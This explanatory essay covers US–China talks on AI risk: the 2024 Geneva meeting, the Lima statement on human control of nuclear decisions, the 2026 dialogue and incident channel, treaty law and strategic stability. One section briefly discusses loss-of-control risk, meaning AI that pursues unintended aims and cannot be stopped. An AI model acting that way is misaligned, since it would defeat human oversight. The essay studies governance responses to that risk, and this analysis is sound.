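# US–China agreements on AI without a shared view of the risk: the 2024 Geneva talks, the nuclear launch statement and the prospects for binding limits

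## The question and the terms needed to judge it

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and since 2024 their governments have held talks about its risks. The talks have produced few results so far. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. In Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the US calls the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue and China calls the AI Dialogue, and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. No treaty between the two countries limits what either may build, deploy or do with AI.

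The two countries got this far without agreeing on why AI is dangerous. At the first talks, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised Chinese misuse of AI, while Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology. They still disagreed in November 2026. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had negotiated over the incident channel, warned on 10 November against illusions about the two countries' differences on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that ten days later he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and said he wanted American laboratories to keep their lead as the best defence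 against them.

The United States and China disagree about the danger of AI, but they have agreed on a few sentences about it. Can this narrow agreement grow into limits that bind both countries, or would they first need to agree on what the danger is?

### Agreeing on a rule, agreeing on the reasons

An interest-based agreement is one that each side accepts for its own reasons, which may differ from the other side's. Suppose two neighbours agree to keep a shared garden gate shut, one because their dog runs off and the other because they worry about burglars. Neither has to persuade the other, and the rule works from the first day because both can see whether the gate is shut.

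The neighbours may disagree about cases the rule doesn't settle. If both are sitting in the garden on a Sunday afternoon, the one who fears burglars sees no harm in leaving the gate open, but the other's dog could still get out. They may also disagree about whether to pay for a lock, since the dog's owner thinks a latch will do. If the dog dies, one of the two reasons for the rule is gone.

A shared risk doctrine is a common account of what the danger is, how it arises and which conduct reduces it. It would settle more of these cases in advance. For example, two neighbours who both worried about the dog would probably agree about Sunday afternoons.

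Like the rule about the gate, the Lima sentence comes without reasons. Human control means that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision, and the 2024 statement does not define it further. But a nuclear decision also depends on nuclear command and control, which is the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state orders, releases or withholds nuclear weapons. A president may give the order personally after software has sorted the radar signals, classified them as an attack and ranked the possible responses. As with the Sunday afternoon question, it is unclear whether this still counts as human control.

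### From a readout to a binding limit

Governments record their agreements in texts of very different weight. The lightest is a readout, a government's own published summary of a meeting, which binds neither state and which the other side has not necessarily approved. Two accounts of one meeting can differ considerably. Bessent described the agreement on military decisions as a major achievement of Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published by China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military AI. Readouts leave things out, so the omission does not prove Bessent wrong.

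Governments sometimes publish separate texts that nearly match. After the September summit, the White House fact sheet and the Chinese list both announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", a next exchange in November and a channel for incidents, but they differed on the name of the technology. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

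A joint statement removes that problem, since all sides approve a single text. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued one in Shenzhen, also on 19 November. They declared their commitment to "strategic stability" and repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 formula that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that the statement set out no steps towards limits on arsenals. Whether a joint statement obliges anyone to act depends on its wording and on the force the governments meant to give it.

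Most such texts amount at best to a political commitment, a statement of intent by governments that creates no obligation under international law. Under the US regulation on reporting agreements to Congress, a text is an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding. The regulation gives the Final Act of the 1975 Helsinki conference on European security as an example of a text with political weight but no legal force. Wording can indicate what the parties intend. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* tells American negotiators to avoid "shall", "agree" and "undertake" in non-binding texts and to prefer "should" or "intend to". It also warns that the title "memorandum of understanding" does not show whether a text is binding, because the United States has signed both binding and non-binding memoranda. This matters here because, according to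 the Chinese list from September, the two militaries plan to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

A state can break a political commitment without breaking the law, but its reputation may suffer, or the other side may stop keeping its own part. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, notes that non-binding texts can carry significant moral and political incentives to comply.

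A confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline or a notification, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting forces. The commitment behind it may be legal or merely political. The AI incident channel is one such measure. Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought that working groups of this kind could keep disputes from escalating. At most, the channel obliges each government to report an incident or to answer when the other calls. That duty is vague for now. Stan observes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident, so a government that did not report one would break no rule in that document.

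A binding limit is a legal obligation between states that restricts what each may build, deploy or do. A state that exceeds the limit violates international law, and a serious enough violation can entitle the other party to suspend or end the agreement. Whether an agreement is binding is separate from verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping it. A treaty can bind its parties without providing for inspections, and a government can use satellites to check whether a rival is keeping a purely political promise.

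### Making a treaty binding at home

International lawyers use "treaty" for any agreement between states that they intend to have legal effect. The American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law* explains that American constitutional law reserves the word for agreements the president has ratified after two-thirds of the Senate consented, which takes 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. Senators could use such a condition to state what the United States understands "human control" to mean.

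An executive agreement binds the United States internationally without the two-thirds vote. The president can make one on his or her own authority or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. But the Arms Control and Disarmament Act bars the government from accepting a militarily significant limit on American forces or armaments except by treaty or with authority from Congress. Many agreements also need a law before American courts can enforce them, as Mulligan describes. This would probably matter for AI, because private companies train the leading American models and a promise between governments does not by itself give a court rules to apply to a company.

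Political commitments require none of these votes, which is much of their appeal to negotiators. However, a 2022 amendment requires the secretary of state to send Congress the text of any non-binding instrument likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The amendment exempts instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. If the planned military memorandum is non-binding, it could fall under that exemption, and Congress might never receive the text.

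The State Council, China's cabinet, oversees treaty negotiations. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its yearly sessions, decides whether to ratify important treaties, and the president ratifies them accordingly. A 1990 law reserves for the committee treaties that are political in nature, that conflict with existing Chinese law or whose parties have made ratification a condition. The State Council can approve many of the others itself. Ratification needs only a majority of the committee's members, and the Communist Party leadership controls the outcome, so the vote is a much smaller obstacle than the one in the US Senate.

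### Strategic stability

Americans and Soviets used the term "strategic stability" for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Theorists call the first part crisis stability and the second arms race stability. Both depend on how many warheads would survive an attack. In a joint statement of June 1990, the two governments said their negotiations would aim to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike.

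Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads, carried ten to a missile on 100 missiles in fixed silos whose locations the other knows. Neither government would accept 200 warheads landing on its own territory for any gain, but either might risk fewer. If one country strikes first and aims two warheads at each of the other's silos, it uses 200 warheads. Each pair has a 90% chance of destroying its target, so on average the attack destroys 90 missiles and the 900 warheads on them. The victim has 100 warheads left to retaliate with, few enough that the attacker might accept the risk, and the attacker still has 800. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first.

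If each country moves 500 of its warheads to submarines that the other cannot find, each has only 50 silos left, and the same kind of attack destroys 45 of them. The victim can still retaliate with 550 warheads, 50 on land and 500 at sea. That is far above the 200 that the attacker could not accept, so the first strike gains nothing. Building more warheads gains nothing either, because an attacker that doubled its arsenal to 2,000 and destroyed every silo would still face the 500 at sea.

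The balance depends on more than the number of warheads. If the attacker builds interceptors that can stop 400 incoming warheads, only 150 of the 550 get through, and the other side has to build more to get back above 200. This is the reasoning behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. Software that could find submarines in ocean sensor data would have a similar effect, even if neither side built new weapons, because the attacker could destroy some of the 500 warheads at sea before they were launched.

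Chinese usage of "strategic stability" is often wider. The list from September 2026 applies the phrase to the China–US relationship as a whole.

### Dates, November 2023 to November 2026

In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) counts Shenzhen as the third meeting between Trump and Xi in 2026. A fourth should follow in Miami in December. Fudan University (2026) gives the dates of the Beijing visit.

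- **15 November 2023:** Biden and Xi meet at Woodside, California.
- **21 March 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts an American resolution on AI, with China among the co-sponsors.
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first official talks on AI, in Geneva.
- **1 July 2024:** The General Assembly adopts a Chinese resolution on AI, with the United States among the co-sponsors.
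- **16 November 2024:** Biden and Xi meet in Lima and affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- **30 October 2025:** Trump and Xi meet in Busan, South Korea.
- **13–15 May 2026:** Trump pays a state visit to Beijing.
- **21 September 2026:** China's state news agency reports an exchange on AI alongside trade consultations, in Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).
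- **23–25 September 2026:** Xi pays a state visit to Washington. The two governments announce the AI dialogue and the incident channel.
- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen. They and Putin issue a joint statement on nuclear risks the same day.

### Three views of what can follow

One view is that matching interests are enough. States need only want the same conduct from each other, even if their reasons differ as much as those of the two neighbours. A second view is that binding limits need a shared concept of stability. A treaty has to specify what to count, what breaks the rule and whether a new invention falls under it, and on this view governments with different ideas of a safe rivalry will disagree about those points. A third view is that the talks will not, or should not, lead to limits. Some who hold it expect that neither country will give up an advantage for a promise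 it cannot check. Others think a limit would be a mistake even if both countries kept it. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed dialogue in September 2026 but said that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

The first two views disagree about whether rivals must understand each other before they sign an agreement. If they can come to understand each other by keeping the agreement, a missing doctrine is no reason to wait. If they must understand each other first, more sentences like the one from Lima will not add up to a treaty. Earlier agreements between rivals are relevant here, as is whether the American and Chinese commitments have become more substantial since 2024 or only more numerous. The two views also disagree about whether anyone can write and check a limit on AI while the parties differ on its purpose.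 The dispute with the third view is partly about the same evidence and partly about how much of a lead in AI a country should be willing to give up in return for a limit on its rival, which evidence alone cannot settle.

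## The Geneva talks of May 2024 and how each government describes AI risk

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva for seven hours on 14 May 2024, with the stated purpose of comparing their views of AI risk. "We're focused on how both sides define risk and safety here," a senior American official told reporters beforehand, according to The Washington Post. If the two governments had a shared view, it should have emerged at this meeting, but they published separate summaries afterwards and no joint text.

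### From Woodside to Geneva

Washington proposed the talks. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk interview, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, who was senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council (NSC), recalled that Beijing at first gave the idea "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials were unhappy about American export controls and did not want to discuss AI safety amid a growing rivalry. Gewirtz said they eventually agreed because other countries were looking to the two powers for leadership and because they saw little downside.

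At Woodside in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to hold the talks, but their governments described the agreement differently. The White House wrote that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese statement was vaguer, as the Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted, and listed AI among areas for cooperation such as counter-narcotics. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence notice, does not mention risk. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi did not settle on a first meeting until April 2024, according to Martina and Hunnicutt in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

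Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their colleagues came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. It included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. The Japan Times (2024) reported that each government sent about nine people. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry or armed forces.

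American officials had set narrow terms on a press call a few days earlier. They wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, especially of advanced systems, and to tell the Chinese directly what worried them. They expected no "deliverables", ruled out joint research, and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). Those policies include the limits on selling advanced chips to China. When reporters asked whether nuclear weapons would take priority, an official declined to say, although the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use them.

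The Americans were also thinking of other countries. One official quoted by the South China Morning Post (2024) said Washington would have more credibility with "much of the world" on AI if it was seen to engage seriously with China on safety.

### Two readouts

Both governments published summaries on 15 May. The American one is *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). Yang's department posted the Chinese one on its WeChat account, and the newsletter Geopolitechs translated it. The summaries agree on who attended, and both call the discussion constructive.

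| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the talks | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI technology, global governance and other concerns of either side |
| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| Complaint | "Misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
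| Route to common rules | A global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Reason to keep talking | "Responsibly managing competition" | Carrying out what the two presidents had agreed |

Each readout leaves out the other side's complaint. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points out that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. It mentions China's digital surveillance system, which relies partly on AI, and some American lawmakers' fear that China might back political deepfakes. Officials on the press call had made a broader charge, that China's use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

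In the Chinese readout, the one substantive view attributed to both sides is that AI brings both opportunities and risks, which was already clear before the talks.

### Why the talks stalled

Four people who attended the meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that Chinese officials also proposed joint research and development. The Americans had publicly ruled out discussing both subjects before they arrived. Officials from the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, attended but were not there to negotiate them.

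A common explanation is that the two delegations were mismatched. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the American side brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also blame a mismatch and advise both governments to pair senior officials with real technical experts next time.

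The attendance lists support this only in part. China sent officials from the bodies that oversee science, industry and the internet, though the lists do not show how expert they were or whether they spoke. The delegations differed more clearly in who led them. Washington put its technology offices in charge, while Beijing chose the diplomats who handle relations with the United States, which suggests that it saw Geneva as one more part of that relationship. MacCarthy and Schonander also write that the meeting focused on military uses of AI. American officials had said beforehand that military uses would come up, but neither readout mentions them, and no defence officials attended, which would be odd for a meeting on that subject.

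Chinese suspicion of American proposals would have remained even with better staffing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks between the two countries, described the problem more mildly in a 2026 Reuters report by Chen, saying that China probably hopes Washington will distinguish "between AI governance and technological containment".

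Sullivan's second reason was that the most extreme risks seemed abstract to Chinese leaders. American laboratories were racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese leaders, he said, were less convinced that it was coming and cared more about spreading existing AI through their economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that China was ever so uninterested in AGI or so unaware of its risks. Both men may be partly right, since officials who suspect a trap have a reason to call a danger theoretical whatever they privately think of it. However, the named witnesses are former American officials, who are interpreting Chinese motives from the outside.

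The two governments never held a second round in the Geneva format. After Sullivan met Wang in Beijing in August 2024, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024) that the two sides had agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) refers only to "next steps" on AI safety and risk. They set no date, and Biden left office five months later. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested.

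In May 2026, the newsletter AI Safety in China described a two-year freeze (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), American officials then hoped for at least one round devoted to AI before Xi's September visit to Washington, but after many delays AI was included in a meeting on trade and other issues.

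Sullivan judges the Geneva talks less harshly than the newspaper accounts do. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he concedes that the talks produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

### Whether export controls belong in a discussion of AI risk

Chinese officials who raised chip controls in Geneva could believe they were keeping to the agenda, because China's own documents treat such restrictions as part of AI governance. The Americans thought they had changed the subject. The fullest early statement of the Chinese position is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published a month before the Woodside summit. It calls for testing, human control and action against terrorists who use AI. It also declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use the technology,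 and it opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" that stand in their way.

The Chinese account of AI treats US controls on chip sales as a danger, while Washington sees them as a safeguard because it fears that China would put the chips to military use. Negotiators can sometimes cover such a disagreement with vague wording, but they could not have done so here because the United States has to either sell the chips or withhold them.

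Access to AI has stayed prominent in Chinese policy. The foreign ministry's page *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists seven position documents from November 2022 to September 2025. Going by the titles, two are about helping other countries acquire and use AI, and one is about military AI.

The two governments have moved closer on open access to AI models. The Chinese initiative calls for AI that the public can obtain "under open-source terms", meaning that anyone may download a model and modify it. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also encouraged open models, because of their "geostrategic value". But the two countries still compete, because each wants the world to build on its own models.

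### Misuse, disinformation and military use

The two governments' concerns overlap most on the use of AI by terrorists and criminals. The Chinese initiative and the Shanghai government's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), issued two months after Geneva, both name terrorists, extremist forces and transnational criminal groups. Sullivan's list of dangers includes cyberattacks on infrastructure, new bioweapons and armed drones in the hands of terrorists. After the Beijing summit in May 2026, Bessent said talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors".

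"Misuse" means different things in the American and Chinese texts. The American readout from Geneva names only one misuser, the Chinese government. The corresponding concern in the Chinese initiative is states that use AI to interfere in other countries' affairs or threaten their sovereignty. American and Chinese officials could therefore agree to "prevent the misuse of AI" while each side meant misuse by the other.

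It is also uncertain how much Beijing fears foreign terrorists. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, suggested to ChinaTalk that Chinese officials have been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons. He thinks they see terrorism as mostly a domestic problem and the United States as the threat from abroad. Sheehan called his own idea "half-baked". Gewirtz, in the same conversation, called it bad and said that the Party plans obsessively for the worst case, and that any lack of concern comes from assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing. If Gewirtz is right, more capable models should bring the two governments' views together without any negotiation, but they may not if Sheehan is right.

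Both governments also use the word "disinformation". The Chinese initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or meddle in other countries' "social systems", and American officials want to stop foreign governments from using AI to interfere in US elections. But Chinese policy also aims to protect what officials there call political security, above all the security of Communist Party rule. According to Sheehan, the first stage of Chinese AI regulation, from 2021 to 2023, concentrated on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI because of their effect on the information people see. Much of this regulation is censorship by American standards. A joint promise to fight disinformation would not settle whether criticism of the Party counted as disinformation.

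The two governments have endorsed similar principles on military AI in separate texts. The Chinese initiative asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using it. The United States wrote a political declaration on the responsible use of AI and autonomous systems in war. By mid-2024 over 50 other countries had backed it, but China declined to sign, according to China-US Focus. RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) notes that both governments have supported looser international efforts, including the 11 guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons that a UN expert group adopted in 2019. Those efforts have not led to a binding rule either.

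### Accidents and loss of control

The accounts are closest on ordinary malfunctions. The Chinese initiative aims to make AI systems easier to explain and predict, and proposes testing them according to how risky they are. Sullivan worries about automated trading that crashes a market and military systems that start a conflict by mistake. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, adds the danger that either country might mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack by the other. In the AI Safety in China survey, she proposes that the two governments discuss terminology, compare test methods and set up channels for reporting incidents.

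Loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people can no longer stop it, is a harder case. China has used the language of control for years. Its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, called for human control of AI at the Security Council in July 2023, according to ETO AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023), and China wrote in its initiative three months later that AI must always remain under human control. Yet Chinese officials reportedly dismissed worries about loss of control in Geneva.

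This may be partly because the words cover several ideas. The Chinese *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a document on AI *anquan* may be about faulty software, hostile foreigners or both. Martina and Hunnicutt noted in 2024 that Chinese authorities wanted the country to have its own "controllable" AI, which seems to mean at least partly AI that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Chinese calls for human control may still be sincere, but an American reader may take them for a statement about rogue AI when they are broader.

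China's technical guidance is better evidence of a change. Two organisations under the internet regulator published an AI safety governance framework in 2024, which Sheehan found very light on the subjects that Americans call AI safety. The 2025 version covered misuse, loss of control and job losses at greater length. People involved told him that these issues were on the agenda but that they had not decided what they thought of them. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute that has built its own tests for extreme risks. A co-founder of the American company Anthropic said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's own. Sheehan still thinks Chinese companies are far behind American laboratories in testing for such risks. He thinks they do little voluntary testing because they already have so many government rules to satisfy.

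In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it to the public. This changed the discussion in Washington and Beijing, though neither government has settled on a view. Sheehan heard from people in contact with the Chinese bureaucracy that some officials regarded Mythos as just another cyber problem, while others seemed shaken. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, cited the model in a May essay and warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. Such essays influence the debate in China but are not government policy.

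American policy has swung further. The Biden administration raised the extreme risks of AI in Geneva. Gewirtz says that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials in the next administration mocked the concept of AI safety, and that a dialogue was impossible because Washington did not want one. After Mythos, Bessent privately recommended that the government review new models before release. Trump later signed an executive order setting up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. But the White House has assured the industry that submitting models for review is voluntary, and at the September summit Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). At the same summit, Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control".

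On that occasion, Xi sounded more like US officials had in 2024 than the American president did. The resemblance has limited significance, because Chinese documents have used Xi's phrase since 2023. But it does show that the United States has no fixed account of AI risk for China to share.

Opinion outside the two governments is also divided. Before Xi's visit, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the two leaders could deal with the danger of losing control of AI in "a one-page document". In May, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor he would be "very wary" of a channel with China and expected it to lead to intellectual property theft. Among the Chinese experts, Xiao wants narrow cooperation where the risks are clearly shared. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favours shared guardrails, but says China would not accept a risk assessment system that the United States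 alone had defined.

### The United Nations and the paired resolutions

The governments also disagree about who should deal with these risks. China wants the UN to be the main channel, and its 2023 initiative supports discussions there about a new international institution to govern AI. China-US Focus explains this partly as a way to keep the US government and US companies from dominating the rules, and partly as an appeal to developing countries that have no leading AI firms. The Biden administration cooperated in UN bodies but focused mostly on the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China. The Trump administration has since opposed global governance of AI in general.

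Yet in 2024 each government co-sponsored the other's resolution in the UN General Assembly. On 21 March the Assembly adopted the American text, its first resolution on AI, without a vote. It encourages countries to make AI "safe, secure and trustworthy", and China was one of 123 co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). On 1 July the Assembly adopted the Chinese text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the United States co-sponsored. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that the resolution urges wealthy countries to close the gap with poorer ones, so that all have equal opportunities to use and benefit from AI.

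The American resolution prioritizes safety and the Chinese one access, much as the two readouts from Geneva do. Bloomberg (2024) called the Chinese resolution non-binding and "largely symbolic", and described it as the latest round in a tug of war between Beijing and Washington. Supporting both resolutions required little of either government. Washington could support equal opportunities for poor countries without selling China more chips, and Beijing could support trustworthy AI without letting foreigners test Chinese models.

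Both governments also wanted the approval of developing countries. Blinken and his colleagues were competing with Beijing for it by promoting AI as a means to the UN's development goals, and a vote against either resolution would have been hard to explain to those countries. The two resolutions are therefore an unusual kind of interest-based agreement, in which the two sides had competing reasons for giving their support. The Geneva meeting took place between the two votes and produced no agreed text, but the Americans had said in advance that they were not seeking one, and the talks were private, with no third country present to impress.

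## The November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, six months after the Geneva talks, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese government published an almost identical sentence. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never said this before. The two presidents still disagreed over technology, and at the same meeting Xi criticised American export controls while Biden defended them.

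### Two governments, three texts

The two governments published the sentence in separate accounts of the meeting, not in a joint statement. The White House account uses the verb "affirmed". China published two accounts. The first, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is dated 8:28 a.m. on 17 November and uses "stressed". The second, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), is a spokesperson's summary dated three and a half hours later and uses "affirmed". The White House calls Biden and Xi "the two leaders", while the Chinese texts call them "the two Presidents". The wording after the verb is the same in all three accounts.

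The ministry used both "affirmed" and "stressed" within one morning, which suggests that it attached no importance to the difference. "Affirmed" sounds slightly more like a commitment, because affirming a need declares that it exists, while stressing it gives it weight. The neighbouring sentences differ more than the verbs do.

| | US readout | First Chinese text | Second Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
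| Human control of the nuclear decision | "Affirmed" | "Stressed" | "Affirmed" |
| International cooperation on AI | Included | Included | Included |
| The need to deal with the risks of AI | Included | Absent | Included |
| Prudence in developing military AI | Included | Absent | Included |

The first Chinese text omits the presidents' discussion of the risks of AI. The spokesperson's summary includes it, in wording close to the American text's, and lists the nuclear sentence among the meeting's "common understandings". None of the three texts gives a reason for the nuclear sentence.

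The sentence requires very little of either government. "Maintain" implies that humans already have control, so neither side had to admit a fault or change a system. The sentence also doesn't mention AI. The American readout links it to AI by placing it between a sentence on AI safety and one on military AI.

### "A good place to start"

Sullivan (2024), in *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, explained the sentence to reporters the same day. When asked how imminent the threat was, he said he did not believe there was an imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. In the long term, he worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. He said they had to begin with basic principles, and that human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons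 was "a good place to start".

On this account, the sentence's content mattered less than the fact that the two governments had managed to agree on one. Sullivan hoped a small agreement would help the rivals understand each other, so he did not think that understanding had to come first.

Sullivan called the sentence a step in nuclear risk reduction, by which he meant practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. He distinguished this from arms control, which deals with how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them. The two governments had held arms control talks in November 2023 but no second round. Sullivan did not predict further steps, and when a reporter asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry out the agreement, he said, "No, obviously not." He also told reporters that the White House would present the sentence "as an agreement", but its readout used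 only "affirmed". The State Department advises American negotiators to avoid "agree" in texts that are not meant to be binding.

### What each side had said before

The American position was already a few years old. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that the main powers declare that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces the statements that followed. Britain promised in June 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. Two months later the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), committing themselves to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing"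 decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The Biden administration repeated this in its October 2022 nuclear policy, promising to keep a human "in the loop". Under a definition the Pentagon adopted in 2012, a weapon with a human in the loop can engage only targets that a person has selected and authorised. A weapon with a human "on the loop" can attack without permission, and the person supervising it can only step in to stop it.

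Congress wrote a narrower version into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. It states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when the armed forces carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the execution of the decision but not the information used to make it. In May 2026 the Trump administration restored the wider version, telling the next NPT conference that the United States would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. This part of American policy survived the change of president, although Sullivan had no assurances in Lima that it would.

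China was slower to make such a statement. On 2 May 2024, less than two weeks before Geneva, State Department official Paul Dean said that Washington would welcome the same statement from China and Russia, according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*. That September, governments at a military AI summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action" that used the wording of the 2022 paper. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed it. China did not, as a reporter reminded Sullivan in Lima. Asked whether Beijing's position had changed since, Sullivan replied that the two sides did not have this agreement at Woodside and now they did, and he left it to reporters "to fill in the gaps".

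Beijing may have found the Lima sentence easier to accept because it was a short promise to one country, while the Seoul document was a longer one drafted for many. The Seoul document covered every critical action that informs or carries out a nuclear decision, and the Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. This is an inference from the wording, and other explanations are possible, including Xi's wish to keep relations steady before Trump took office.

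In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, China called for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to stay under human control. The call covers more than nuclear weapons, but "ultimate" responsibility could mean that a person approves each attack or only that a person answers for it afterwards.

### Why each side agreed

Sullivan said in Lima that one American reason for the statement was to avoid mistakes and miscalculation. This amounts to a fear that a malfunction or a misread signal could lead to a war that neither government wants. A second reason can be inferred from earlier American policy. The statement repeated part of that policy, so Washington gave up nothing by agreeing to it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also linked the statement to concern about Russian sabre-rattling. If this interpretation is right, Washington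 was partly addressing Moscow.

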